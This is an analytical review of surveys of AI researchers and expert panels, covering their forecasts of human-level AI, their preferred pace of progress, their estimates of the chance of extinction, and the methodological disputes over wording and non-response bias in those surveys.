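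Expectations for the near future changed much less. The date for a 10% chance of HLMI moved two years earlier but was still later than the date given in 2016. Respondents also gave dates for narrower tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a best-selling novel. Of the 32 tasks in both the 2022 and 2023 surveys, 21 had earlier forecasts in 2023 and 11 had later ones, with an average shift of one year. Of the 18 tasks that can be compared with 2016, 15 had later forecasts. Some of the later forecasts have since proved too late.

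The median view of recursive self-improvement was the same in all three rounds. Respondents gave "about even" odds that one argument was broadly correct: that AI doing nearly all research could make technological progress more than ten times faster in under five years. The median respondent gave only a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than humans at every profession within two years of HLMI. Only a minority of these researchers expected the 18-month timetable of Kokotajlo's organisation.

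### Why full automation came out at 2116

Respondents in 2023 expected full automation of occupations to become feasible 69 years after HLMI, and the gap was also more than 60 years in the other two rounds. But full automation should be feasible no later than HLMI, because occupations are made up of tasks, and machines that could do every task better and more cheaply could do every occupation too.

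The preceding instructions and questions may explain part of the difference. Only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science would continue undisturbed, so some might have allowed for wars or other disasters when they estimated the date of full automation. Just before answering about full automation, respondents had also estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and had named an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated. The jobs they named were most often in computing and mathematics. Thinking of a hard case probably makes full automation look further off.

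Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) suggest two other possible explanations for the gap. "Occupation" may bring physical work to mind more than "task" does, and some respondents may have estimated when machines would be adopted, despite being told to consider only feasibility. Grace and colleagues do not know which explanation is right. To the extent that the two questions describe the same event, the gap is a framing effect, meaning that the wording caused the difference in answers.

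Other answers conflict in a similar way. Respondents expected machines to do every task in 24 years, but to take 27 years to solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. They also expected AI research to be automated later than HLMI. Only some respondents saw each question, so the averages can conflict even if no individual gave contradictory answers. Still, anyone who cites a single date is choosing between inconsistent answers.

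A smaller change in wording also affected the forecasts. Half the respondents were asked how many years it would take for the chance of HLMI to reach certain fixed probabilities. The other half were asked how likely HLMI was within fixed numbers of years. The first group's answers implied a 50% chance of HLMI within 17 years, and the second group's implied a 50% chance within 34 years. Grace and colleagues weighted the two versions equally because they had no evidence that either was more accurate.

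They also tried a more indirect method, asking respondents how much of the distance to human-level ability their research area had covered since they entered it, then extending that rate in a straight line. The median projection was 19 years.

For these reasons, 2047 is a poor guide to when human-level AI will arrive and an uncertain guide to what researchers believed. The shift to earlier dates between 2022 and 2023 is more reliable, because the wording stayed the same and the dates for both HLMI and full automation moved earlier. Even the longer of the two HLMI estimates in 2023, 34 years, was shorter than the combined estimate of 37 years in 2022. Between 2016 and 2022, the date for full automation moved 26 years later while the date for HLMI hardly changed. Only 97 people answered the full-automation question in 2016, so the change in that date may be mostly noise.

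### How fast respondents wanted progress to be

The 2023 round also included a question about preferences. Grace and colleagues asked which rate of worldwide AI progress over the next five years "would make you feel most optimistic for ...". They told respondents to "assume any change in speed affects all projects equally".

| Preferred rate | Much slower | Somewhat slower | Current speed | Somewhat faster | Much faster |
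|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of answers | 4.8% | 29.9% | 26.9% | 22.8% | 15.6% |

In total, 34.7% preferred slower progress and 38.4% preferred faster progress. More than half of respondents wanted only a modest change in one direction or the other, and three times as many chose "much faster" as "much slower". A substantial minority of AI researchers therefore wanted a slowdown in 2023.

The instruction about all projects removes the worry about losing ground to China or to rival companies, so someone could choose "somewhat slower" and still oppose a national pause. The question is also about what would make people hopeful, so a respondent who distrusts governments might prefer slower progress but oppose any law to bring it about. Support for a slowdown policy may therefore have been lower than 34.7%.

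"Current speed" also meant the speed in October 2023, and a respondent who was content with that might object to the faster pace that Amodei reports in 2026. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. This result isn't directly comparable with the 35% from 2023, because the 2023 question offered no option to stop and concerned global progress as a whole. AI Impacts reports no answers to its pace question from earlier rounds, so its surveys don't show a trend either.

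In 2023, 70% of respondents thought society should give safety research a higher priority, twice the share who preferred slower progress. Many researchers evidently wanted more work on the risks but not less work on capabilities. The share who wanted safety research given a higher priority had been 49% in 2016 and 68% in 2022, so most of the increase came before ChatGPT.

### The chance of extinction

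Each respondent in 2023 received one of three questions about the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

| Cause named in the question | Mean, 2022 | Mean, 2023 | Median, 2022 | Median, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 15.7% | 16.2% | 5% | 5% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 20.5% | 19.4% | 10% | 10% |
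| Future AI advances, within 100 years | Not asked | 14.4% | Not asked | 5% |

The means are much higher than the medians because a minority gave very high numbers. Wording also affected these answers. People asked about extinction from losing control of AI gave a higher probability than people asked about extinction from AI advances of any kind, even though the second includes the first and so can't be less likely. Perhaps naming a specific cause makes the outcome easier to imagine.

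Answers to the repeated questions hardly changed between 2022 and 2023, but this is weaker evidence of stable opinion than it appears. Only 149 people answered the first question in 2022, and their answers varied widely. The mean therefore has a standard error of about 1.8 percentage points, and a real change of two or three points could easily have gone unnoticed.

In a related question with a larger sample in both years, all respondents divided 100% between five long-run outcomes of HLMI, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median for the worst outcome was 5% in all three rounds, but the mean fell from 14% in 2022 to 9% in 2023, and the share of people who gave it at least a 10% chance fell from 48% to 38%. In the year when the pause letter and the statement on extinction drew wide attention to the danger, published researchers moved their forecast for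 HLMI 13 years earlier but, on this measure, became slightly less worried about it. The average probability of an extremely good outcome also fell a little.

In 2023, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, although nearly half of these optimists still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. In another group of respondents, 55% attributed other people's worries about AI largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of AI research. A researcher can hold both opinions, for example by thinking that the public fears the wrong things, but arguments about extinction that cite the risk estimates seldom mention the result about misunderstandings.

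### Disputes over the method

The extinction results drew most of the criticism. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, refused to take part because he thought many of the questions assumed the outlook of people who fear an AI catastrophe. Other critics called the questions leading, or suspected that the 15% who answered were unusually worried. The project's funding added to the suspicion because it came from Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which both fund AI safety work. Grace replies that such funding has been easy to find, so the project has little reason to please its funders, and that much of the money was spent on payments meant to make the sample more representative.

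The suspicion about who answered is that the survey has non-response bias, meaning that the people who answered differ from those who didn't. Most of Grace's October 2025 reply addresses this. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress". Some recipients opened the survey and left without answering, but they could see only the first three pages, and extinction came up on the third. Of those who answered any question, 95% reached the end. AI Impacts also notes that a 15% response rate is ordinary for such a large mailing, and compares it with the 4% rate of a 2025 University College London survey.

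Grace and colleagues also looked up public information on 369 people who had answered and 589 who hadn't. People working in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women 66% as common. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations and people in Asia were also less likely to take part. Respondents who had studied in Asia as undergraduates expected HLMI 11 years earlier than other respondents, so a more representative sample would probably have given a slightly earlier date. The shortage of industry staff matters more for the debate over pace, because many of them work at the companies that train frontier models, while the average answers come disproportionately from academics.

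Grace's best evidence comes from people who had barely considered the subject. Among respondents who had given little or very little thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, the median probability of extinction or disempowerment was still 5%. They are unlikely to have taken the survey in order to raise an alarm. For those who had thought about it a lot, the median was 9%. (The journal article also states that 71% of the people who had thought a lot gave extremely bad outcomes more than a 10% chance. That is incompatible with the median of 5% it gives elsewhere for people who had thought more, and is probably an error.)

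This evidence is much stronger against the charge of biased recruitment than against the charge of leading questions. Being asked about a risk may most easily influence people who have never thought about it. In a separate study that Grace discusses, members of the public gave probabilities of extinction from AI almost a million times lower after they saw examples of rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and were asked to answer in the same form. Grace finds it hard to believe that a researcher who meant one in a million would write 5% when 0% and 1% were available. She also notes that half the respondents considered everyday harms such as misinformation and inequality before they saw any mention of extinction. Both points are fair, but they don't show that the same researchers would have written 5% if they had first seen examples like the lightning one.

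Grace concedes that experts' forecasts are inconsistent and unreliable, and that non-response bias is hard to remove completely. She suggests that paying some people much more than $50 would help measure that bias. She accepts that nobody knows how many respondents were thinking of literal extinction, because the questions included permanent disempowerment and some people wrote about other disasters. The median of 5% is therefore good evidence that concern extended well beyond AI safety specialists, but it is a poor guide to how large the risk is.

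### New samples and changes of mind

Each round surveyed a new sample of researchers. The fall in the average date from 2060 to 2047 shows that opinion among published researchers shifted, but not how many individuals changed their minds. The average could have fallen without anyone doing so, if people with shorter timelines replaced people with longer ones.

The addition of new venues in 2023 does not explain the fall. Grace and colleagues found that researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML gave dates for HLMI within about three months of those who had published only at the added venues. They also found that time in the field had no significant effect on timelines, which suggests that an influx of newcomers wasn't responsible either. However, the comparison by time in the field had only 36 to 65 people in each group and could have missed a moderate difference. Still, a shift of 13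 years in little more than one year is very large for turnover alone, so many researchers probably revised their forecasts.

One question in the surveys asks researchers to look back on their own experience. In 2023, 60% said that progress in their area of AI had been faster in the second half of their time working on it, and 17% said the first half. In 2016, well before ChatGPT, the figures were 67% and 10%. So a sense that progress was speeding up was already common when average timelines were barely moving, and it cannot by itself explain why timelines shortened so abruptly in 2023.

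Stable averages are just as hard to interpret. The median probability of an extremely bad outcome was 5% in every round. This could be because seven years of progress didn't change researchers' minds, or because many became more worried while a similar number became less worried. The only way to count how many moved in each direction would be to survey the same people again.

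## Other surveys of AI researchers, from 2022 to 2026

Since 2022, several groups have used one-off surveys to reach researchers whom AI Impacts missed and to ask questions it left out, including when people should build AGI. These surveys can't show how many researchers have changed their minds either.

The earliest survey took place in May and June 2022, before ChatGPT's release, when Julian Michael and colleagues surveyed researchers in natural language processing, the branch of AI concerned with text and speech. They based their main results on 327 people who had recently published at the field's leading conferences. The largest survey is by a team at University College London (UCL). *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 4,260 answers from researchers who had recently published AI papers. Severin Field had only 111 respondents for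 *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* but asked them directly when people should build AGI.

Three other surveys appeared in 2025. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) surveyed 475 researchers for a report on the future of the field. Bao and colleagues surveyed 2,352 scientists who publish on AI, and the Pew Research Center surveyed 1,013 American experts. In 2026 the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting about threats to humanity's survival, produced a survey of leading figures in AI safety.

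| Survey | When people answered | Answers analysed | Response rate, where known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language-processing researchers | May–June 2022 | 327 | About 5% of the target group |
| O'Donovan and colleagues (UCL) | 20 June–22 July 2024 | 4,260 | 7.6% began it, 4.3% analysed |
| Pew | August–October 2024 | 1,013 | — |
| *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* | Between June 2024 and January 2025 | 111 | 10% |
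| AAAI | Published March 2025 | 475 | — |
| Bao and colleagues | Published 2025 | 2,352 | 8% |
| AI safety leaders | 2026 | 59 | — |

The UCL team's results describe opinion in the summer of 2024, although its paper dates from March 2026 and Tech Brew (2025) reported some of the results nearly a year earlier. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, a model trained to work through a problem before answering, in September 2024. The other surveys of general researchers are also from 2025 or earlier, so none of them covers the field's reaction to the much stronger models of 2026.

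The UCL team emailed 99,516 authors chosen at random from an online archive where scientists post papers, and offered no payment. O'Donovan and colleagues report a response rate of 7.6%, which counts everyone who began the questionnaire. AI Impacts quotes 4% for the same survey, which matches the number of responses the team analysed. The archive's AI categories also include scientists who apply AI in other fields and social scientists who study it, so the sample is broader than that of AI Impacts. Like AI Impacts, the team heard mainly from academics, with 77% of respondents working in universities or research organisations.

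### When people should build AGI

Field defined AGI as AI that does scientific and technical research better than the best human scientists. Respondents then chose one of four positions on when to build it.

| Group | As fast as possible | Soon, but not as fast as possible | Eventually, but not soon | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 23% | 28% | 42% | 7% |
| Academics | 23% | 28% | 40% | 9% |
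| Industry | 36% | 29% | 29% | 7% |
| AI safety researchers | 0% | 25% | 75% | 0% |
| Other | 29% | 29% | 43% | 0% |

These percentages fit a total of 86 answers exactly: 57 from academics, 14 from people in industry, 8 from safety researchers and 7 from others. Roughly a fifth of the 111 respondents therefore seem to have skipped the question. Of the rest, 44 chose one of the two faster options and 42 chose "eventually" or "never".

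The apparently large differences between occupations are based on very few people. Five people in industry chose "as fast as possible", and if one of them had answered differently, the figure would have fallen from 36% to 29%. The safety researchers stand out more, since six of the eight chose "eventually, but not soon". None of them chose "never", although five academics and one person in industry did. Most of the safety researchers came from a fellowship in Cambridge that Field also belonged to, so they may be more alike than safety researchers in general.

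"Eventually, but not soon" is also ambiguous, because respondents could choose it out of caution or because they thought AGI was too far off to build soon. The second reason probably applies to some academics, since 42% of all respondents agreed that AGI is "too far away to be worth worrying about". The safety researchers, who were the most reluctant to build AGI soon, mostly rejected that statement. They were also more likely than the others to think existing methods could produce AGI, averaging 3.57 on a five-point scale of agreement, compared with 2.40 for academics and 2.29 for people in industry.

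Field found that people who wanted AGI sooner tended to think of future AI as a tool without goals of its own, and to believe that catastrophic risks are overstated. Respondents who wanted AGI soon also agreed more strongly that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, averaging 3.4 out of 5, compared with 1.8 among those who wanted it never built. Much of the disagreement about pace in this sample may therefore rest on a technical disagreement about control, which evidence from real systems could help to settle.

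Most respondents took the dangers seriously in some sense, whatever pace they preferred. Field found that 77% thought technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and only 17% thought safety work often slows progress and wastes time. But 43% thought people generally overstate catastrophic risks, so at least a fifth of the sample must have thought both that researchers should be concerned about these risks and that people generally overstate them.

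### How well researchers know the ideas of AI safety

Field also tested whether many researchers dismiss AI safety without knowing much about it. Respondents rated their familiarity with four ideas from safety research and four from ordinary machine learning. Of the safety ideas, the alignment problem is the difficulty of making an AI system pursue the aims people intend. Scalable oversight means supervising a system whose work is too complex or plentiful for people to check directly. Instrumental convergence is the prediction that advanced systems with very different goals will pursue some of the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. Coherent extrapolated volition, the most obscure of the four, is Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI should do what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly.

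| Idea | Share of academics who had at most heard of it | Share of all respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Coherent extrapolated volition | 80% | 77% |
| Instrumental convergence | 70% | 63% |
| Scalable oversight | 63% | 58% |
| Alignment problem | 30% | 33% |
| Markov random fields | 44% | 41% |
| Empirical risk minimisation | 26% | 43% |
| Logistic regression | 0% | 2% |
| Machine learning algorithms | 0% | 0% |

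The opening summary of *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* puts the share of respondents who had heard of instrumental convergence at only 21%, lower than in the detailed results. That figure is probably the share who knew the idea fairly well or better.

Field found that the least worried respondents were also the least familiar with these ideas, and recommends better teaching of the basic concepts. But knowing the terms is an imperfect measure of whether someone has considered the problem. Although 63% knew little or nothing about instrumental convergence, 51% agreed that sufficiently advanced AI would spontaneously develop drives for self-preservation and control, so at least 14% accepted something close to the prediction while knowing little or nothing about the concept. The safety researchers knew somewhat less than the others about technical machine learning topics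 such as Markov random fields, a way of representing how variables depend on one another. Each group knows its own literature best, and teaching engineers safety terms might change fewer minds than Field hopes.

### Other evidence about the preferred pace

Tech Brew reports that about four in ten respondents to the UCL survey opposed developing AI as quickly as possible, while 29% were in favour. Those opposed did not necessarily want a slowdown, since someone who was content with the pace in 2024 or wanted it only a little faster could give the same answer.

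In the UCL sample, the 51% who thought AGI was inevitable were more likely to favour fast development and saw more benefits in AI overall. Perhaps they considered delay pointless, or perhaps AI enthusiasts are more inclined to believe in AGI. The pattern was reversed among Field's safety researchers, who were more confident that AGI is achievable but wanted to postpone it. Expecting powerful AI therefore doesn't consistently lead researchers to favour speed or caution, and their view of its dangers may matter more.

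When AAAI's survey asked respondents to choose a priority, 77% preferred designing systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit, and 23% preferred pursuing AGI directly. That choice is little evidence of their views on pace, because a person can want both rapid progress and acceptable risks. More directly, the association's report found that 70% opposed halting AGI research until people can fully control such systems. Full control is a demanding condition, so some of that 70% might accept a shorter or more limited pause.

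Only a minority of respondents chose the fastest option for AI progress in the three surveys from 2023 and 2024 that offered it. The share was 16% in AI Impacts' 2023 survey ("much faster"), 23% in Field's and 29% in UCL's. These figures don't show a trend, because the wording and samples differed. In Field's survey, the only one of the three that offered "never" as an answer, even fewer respondents wanted AGI never to exist than chose the fastest option.

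Sandle reported in Digital Journal on 7 November 2026 that a majority in one survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. Web and news searches turn up no primary report, so it is unclear who answered or how the question was worded. Either detail could completely change what the result means, because many people regard slowing and stopping very differently, and the majority would mean little if the survey had recruited through safety groups. If the sample was representative, this would be the most important result of all, because it would show broad support for restraint after the advances of 2026. Until the primary report is found, the result is no evidence that researchers have become more cautious since 2023.

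The summit survey's selection, by contrast, was known and deliberate. Its respondents were leaders and prominent thinkers in AI safety and the study of existential risk, and the published data cover the 59 who agreed to release their answers. The data can show what an influential community believes, but not how common its beliefs are among AI researchers. One critic objected that the results were described as what safety leaders agree on, though the guests came largely from one social circle and other groups, such as campaigners for a pause, have different views. The person who ran the survey accepted that a meeting about existential risk draws a particular crowd, but thought the answers showed a wide range of opinion. Timelines apparently varied much less than in AI Impacts' 2023 survey. The summit's question set a lower bar (90%, where AI Impacts had required "every task"), but a more likely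 explanation is that people who work in the same community and read the same arguments reach similar dates.

The available surveys suggest that Americans are much more likely than researchers to think AI is developing too fast. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, report an October poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC in which 64% of adults called AI's development too fast, 27% about right and 8% too slow. Among AI Impacts' respondents in 2023, 35% wanted slower progress and 38% wanted faster progress. Different wording may explain part of the gap. Researchers' views may also have changed in the three years between the surveys, since by autumn 2026 even the heads of frontier companies were calling for a slowdown. Comparing the public's views with researchers' current views would require a new survey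 of researchers. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found in September 2026 that Americans wanted to slow AI development rather than stop it.

### Doubts that existing methods lead to AGI

The most quoted result from the AAAI survey is about capabilities rather than preferences. 76% of respondents thought that "scaling up current AI approaches", which means training similar models with more data and computing power, was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Live Science reported this under the title *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree*, which is a much stronger claim. Respondents could doubt that scaling alone is enough and still think today's models will form part of an AGI once somebody adds the missing pieces. They could also expect somebody to find those pieces soon.

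Field's respondents expressed a similar doubt, with only 27% agreeing that existing machine learning methods can produce AGI. Half of the UCL sample, however, considered AGI inevitable. The two surveys questioned different people, but the opinions are compatible, because AGI could be inevitable and still require an invention that nobody has made. This is close to LeCun's position, and the surveys suggest that many researchers in 2024 shared his doubts about existing methods, even if few shared his confidence in a rival design.

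"Current approaches" meant something different in 2024 than it would now, because companies have since relied much more on reinforcement learning. Someone who said that scaling would fail might see reinforcement learning as the missing ingredient or as more scaling. What models have achieved since therefore can't settle whether the 76% were right. The result does show that most of the researchers asked did not expect AGI to follow automatically from spending more on the methods they knew.

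Researchers may also be poor judges of what their colleagues think about scaling. In 2022, Michael and colleagues asked language-processing researchers for their own opinions and for a guess at their colleagues'. Only 17% agreed that scaled-up versions of existing techniques could solve practically any important problem in their field, but the average guess was that 47% would agree. Sceptics could easily have felt outnumbered even though they were a large majority, perhaps because those who agreed were better known or talked more. O'Donovan and colleagues similarly think that a few technology leaders and famous scientists dominate the wider debate.

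### How researchers weigh benefits against risks

In the UCL survey, 87% of researchers thought that AI's benefits outweighed its risks or that the two were balanced, and 9% thought the risks were greater. Britain's Office for National Statistics had earlier asked the public nearly the same question, and the figures were 57% and 28%. Fewer than 1% of researchers thought AI couldn't have a positive effect on people's lives, compared with 36% of the British public.

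The 87% includes researchers who consider the dangers as large as the benefits, so it is not a measure of approval. It also doesn't show how large respondents think the dangers or benefits are. It could include both a researcher who expects AI to cure most cancers but sees a serious chance of disaster, and one who expects AI to bring only slight benefit and slight harm.

Bao and colleagues measured the two judgments separately and compared scientists with a sample of the public. They used latent profile analysis, a statistical method that groups people by similar patterns of answers. O'Donovan and colleagues summarise the results.

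| Profile | Scientists | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Ambivalent (high risks and high benefits) | 40.9% | 21.2% |
| Ambiguous | 28.8% | 45.9% |
| Positive | 20.6% | 4.4% |
| Sceptical | 9.5% | 25.3% |
| Indifferent | 0.2% | 3.1% |

Scientists were more likely than the public to be positive about AI, but twice as many scientists were ambivalent as positive. The largest group of people who publish on AI thought it would bring both great good and great harm. This helps to explain why so many researchers in the other surveys wanted more safety work without wanting less progress. It also makes ambivalent researchers hard to recruit to either side of the argument over pace, since they lose something whether AI moves fast or slowly.

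Pew's results were similar. Its experts were far more hopeful than the American public, with 56% expecting AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. Despite this optimism, 56% of the experts worried more that the government would regulate AI too little than too much, almost the same as the 58% of the public who did. Neither question measures support for a slowdown, however, because rules can govern how people use AI without limiting how fast its capabilities grow.

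### Why surveys seem to contradict each other about extinction

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that half of AI Impacts' respondents gave extinction or a similar catastrophe a probability of 5% or more. In the UCL survey, 3% of researchers named existential risk as their biggest worry about AI. These figures are compatible, since a researcher can give extinction a 5% probability and still worry more about something else, but people on opposite sides of the debate quote them against each other.

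Suppose 100 researchers each put the chance of extinction from AI at 5% and the chance that fake videos will distort elections at 90%. All of them would count toward the AI Impacts result. If they all worried most about the fake videos, because that harm was almost certain and already under way, none would count toward the UCL result. Their answers would still be consistent, because AI Impacts asked how likely an outcome was, while the UCL team asked which of many worries came first.

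The 3% also looks smaller than it is because the UCL question was open-ended. The team sorted 3,718 answers into 51 categories, assigning up to three to each answer, and no worry came close to a majority. If the answers had been spread evenly, each category would have received about 2%.

| Greatest worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
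| Effect on jobs | 7.1% |
| Hype | 5.1% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3% |

The boundaries between categories matter too. An answer about AI making important decisions without sharing human interests went under alignment and control, though a person worried about losing control may well have extinction in mind. The two categories add up to at most 7%, or less if some answers fell into both. Even combined, they would only about equal jobs, and would rank behind malicious use, misuse and misinformation. More people named hype than existential risk, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that researchers in general are very worried about human extinction.

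O'Donovan and colleagues go further and conclude that researchers tend to see AI as "normal technology", in Narayanan and Kapoor's sense, rather than as a potential superintelligence. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, by a member of the team, concludes that they aren't. The survey doesn't support such a strong claim, because a person's greatest worry doesn't reveal their second or third, and half of the same sample thought AGI was inevitable. The 3% figure does show that existential risk isn't foremost in most researchers' minds when nobody suggests it to them.

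The AI Impacts result has the opposite weakness because the survey's wording was suggestive, an objection raised by critics quoted in Scientific American. O'Donovan and colleagues object to asking for probabilities at all, because they think researchers have no special ability to foresee such events and a single number hides how uncertain they are. These objections are reasons to distrust 5% as an estimate of the danger, but weaker reasons to dismiss it as a sign of what researchers think. People probably express more concern when prompted than they feel from day to day, and less when an open question allows only one answer than they would if asked about it directly.

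A third figure, from the 2022 survey of language-processing researchers, often appears alongside the other two. Improve the News' *Survey* reports it as 36% of researchers fearing a "nuclear level" catastrophe. Those researchers had agreed only that decisions by AI systems could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. They could agree without fearing such a catastrophe or thinking it probable. Someone who put the chance at 5% might also have refused to call it plausible, so the 64% who didn't agree need not have thought the risk was zero. The same report mentions that only 41% wanted AI regulated, which suggests that some of those who accepted the possibility of disaster in 2022 had not drawn a political conclusion from it.

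The probability researchers give to extinction matters more to the argument over pace than how they rank their worries, because a 5% chance is large enough to affect the decision even for someone who thinks more about misinformation. In the version of Jones's model where society takes the whole risk at once, 5% is slightly more risk than society should accept for 10% growth if γ is 2 and AI doesn't raise life expectancy. But people decide what to campaign for, sign or study partly by what worries them most. A researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 5% but worries more about fake videos may tell a pollster they support a slowdown but do nothing to bring one about.

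## A repeated expert panel and in-depth interviews

A panel survey can separate changes of mind from changes in who answered because the same people respond each time. The one-off surveys and AI Impacts' fresh samples could not do this.

A repeated panel also makes small changes easier to detect, because habitual optimists and pessimists are compared with themselves. Suppose n people answer each time and their answers have a standard deviation of σ. With two separate samples, the change in the average has a standard error of σ√(2/n). If the same people answer twice, it is σ√(2(1 − ρ)/n), where ρ is the correlation between a person's first and second answers. If ρ is 0.8, the second standard error is less than half the first.

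### Who sits on the panel

The Forecasting Research Institute began the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025 and plans to survey it about once a month for at least three years. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) call LEAP the first continuous panel survey of AI experts in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*. The nearest precedent they found was a pair of studies that traced some of AI Impacts' 2016 respondents and compared their later answers with their earlier ones.

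The panel's experts are people a government might consult about AI, and fewer than half of them build or study AI systems. Of the 339 who answered at least one of the first three surveys, 119 worked on AI policy, 76 were computer scientists, 76 worked in the AI industry and 68 were economists. Ten of the computer scientists were among the 200 most-cited authors in AI. The institute asks the same questions of 60 superforecasters, who have a record of accurate forecasts across many subjects, and of about 1,400 members of the American public.

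Each survey has five or six questions. Experts can earn $2,000 a year for answering all of them, and the institute gives prizes for accurate forecasts and for good written explanations. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys, nearly three times as long as AI Impacts' 2023 survey took. The median superforecaster spent 90 minutes.

Company staff were the hardest to recruit. Only 57 of the 1,640 industry professionals on the institute's lists took part (3.5%), compared with 96 of 881 policy specialists (11%). Employees of the labs that had trained the largest models made up 18% of the people invited but 8% of those who answered. People with ties to effective altruism were overrepresented, at 28% of respondents and 14% of invitees. Murphy and colleagues gave some answers more weight than others to correct for these differences, and the main results hardly changed.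 This suggests that the large share of effective altruists did not distort the results much. It is weaker evidence about staff at the leading labs, because few of them took part and weighting works only if their views match those of the staff who didn't.

Experts generally expected more AI progress than the public did. The first three surveys included 68 forecasts in which one direction clearly meant more progress. The public expected less progress than experts in 71% of them and more in 21%. Superforecasters' answers did not differ significantly from experts' in 69%, and in most of the rest superforecasters expected less progress. For example, the median expert thought driverless cars would provide 20% of American ride-hailing trips by the end of 2030, while the median superforecaster said 8% and the median member of the public said 12%.

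### The change in expected impact by 2040

In its first survey, in the summer of 2025, the institute asked how much AI would affect human society by 2040. It repeated the question between 20 April and 11 May 2026. Panellists answered on the Technological Richter Scale, a ten-level ranking devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. Credit cards are at level 7 (a "technology of the decade"), electricity is at level 8 ("of the century"), agriculture is at level 9 ("of the millennium") and the rise of humans is at level 10.

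Each panellist divided 100% probability among levels 5 to 10, which gives that person's expected level. Someone who put 50% on level 7 and 50% on level 8 would have an expected level of 7.5. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* compares the answers of people who responded both times, including 264 experts and superforecasters.

| Mean expected level for 2040 | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
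|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

A rise of 0.20 in the experts' average is a modest revision, equivalent to each expert moving 20 percentage points of probability up by one level. Superforecasters moved about twice as far and closed half of their gap with the experts, while the public fell a little further behind both groups.

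Individual answers changed more than the averages did, and in both directions. While 74% of participants stayed within one point of their first answer, 15% rose by more than a point, becoming much more impressed with AI's prospects, and 11% fell by more than a point. One point on this scale is the difference between credit cards and electricity, so many of the 74% may also have revised their views noticeably. Some of the larger changes may be due to carelessness, or to the difficulty of dividing 100% between six levels in the same way nine months later.

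Experts mainly came to consider the lower levels less likely. Among all respondents to each survey, the average probability of level 8 or higher rose from 63% to about 70%, while that of level 9 or higher rose only from 32% to about 35%. Among experts who answered both surveys, the share who considered level 8 the most likely outcome rose from 38% to 53%. More of them had come to see AI as comparable to electricity, but relatively few had begun to compare it to agriculture.

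Panellists can see one another's forecasts when the institute publishes its results, which may have contributed to the change. Level 8 was already the experts' central forecast in 2025, so some may have moved toward it after learning what their colleagues thought. Panellists also spend much more time forecasting AI than most researchers do, so they may change their minds sooner. The comparison also excludes about a third of the experts and superforecasters who took part in the early surveys, because they didn't answer both times.

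The question also measures impact, which isn't quite the same as the pace of AI progress. Someone could give a higher answer in 2026 because businesses were adopting AI sooner than expected, without expecting the technology itself to improve faster. And the second survey closed in May, before the sharp acceleration that Amodei dates to about the summer of 2026.

### A median date of 2050 for AGI

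The spring 2026 survey defined AGI as a commercially available system that can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must do so on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in each job, and cost no more than five times as much as human labour. Panellists gave the probability that more than half of the panel would agree, before 2100, that such a system existed. They then estimated when this would happen, assuming it did.

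The median expert gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100 and, if it arrives by then, a median date of 2050. Under the same condition, the experts put a 25% chance on 2039 or earlier and a 75% chance on 2065 or earlier. Superforecasters also said 80%, with a median date of 2047.

Without the condition, the dates are later. An expert who held exactly these median views would give AGI a 40% chance of arriving by 2050 (80% × 50%), and would reach 50% between 2050 and 2065. That is later than the 2047 date from AI Impacts' 2023 survey, although HLMI was in most respects a harder target, since it included physical work and required machines to be cheaper than people. But the two surveys questioned different kinds of experts, and panellists may have allowed time for a majority to recognise AGI after it arrived. Despite its report's title, the institute repeated only the question about impact. It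 has just one set of AGI dates, so it can't yet show whether panellists' timelines have shortened.

### The dispute over "rapid progress"

The first survey also described three possible states of AI at the end of 2030. Under rapid progress, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, outcompetes any human software engineer and independently develops new cures for cancer. Under slow progress, it is a useful assistant that seldom produces original solutions to hard problems. Experts predicted "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" each description, at the end of 2030, as the best match for reality. Their average predictions were 23% for rapid progress and 28% for slow progress.

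In November 2025, Murphy and colleagues reported these answers as probabilities, writing that the average expert saw a 23% chance of the rapid scenario. They contrasted this figure with the forecasts of company leaders who expected human-level or superhuman AI by 2026–2029. Within two weeks, a critic objected that a predicted share of votes isn't a probability.

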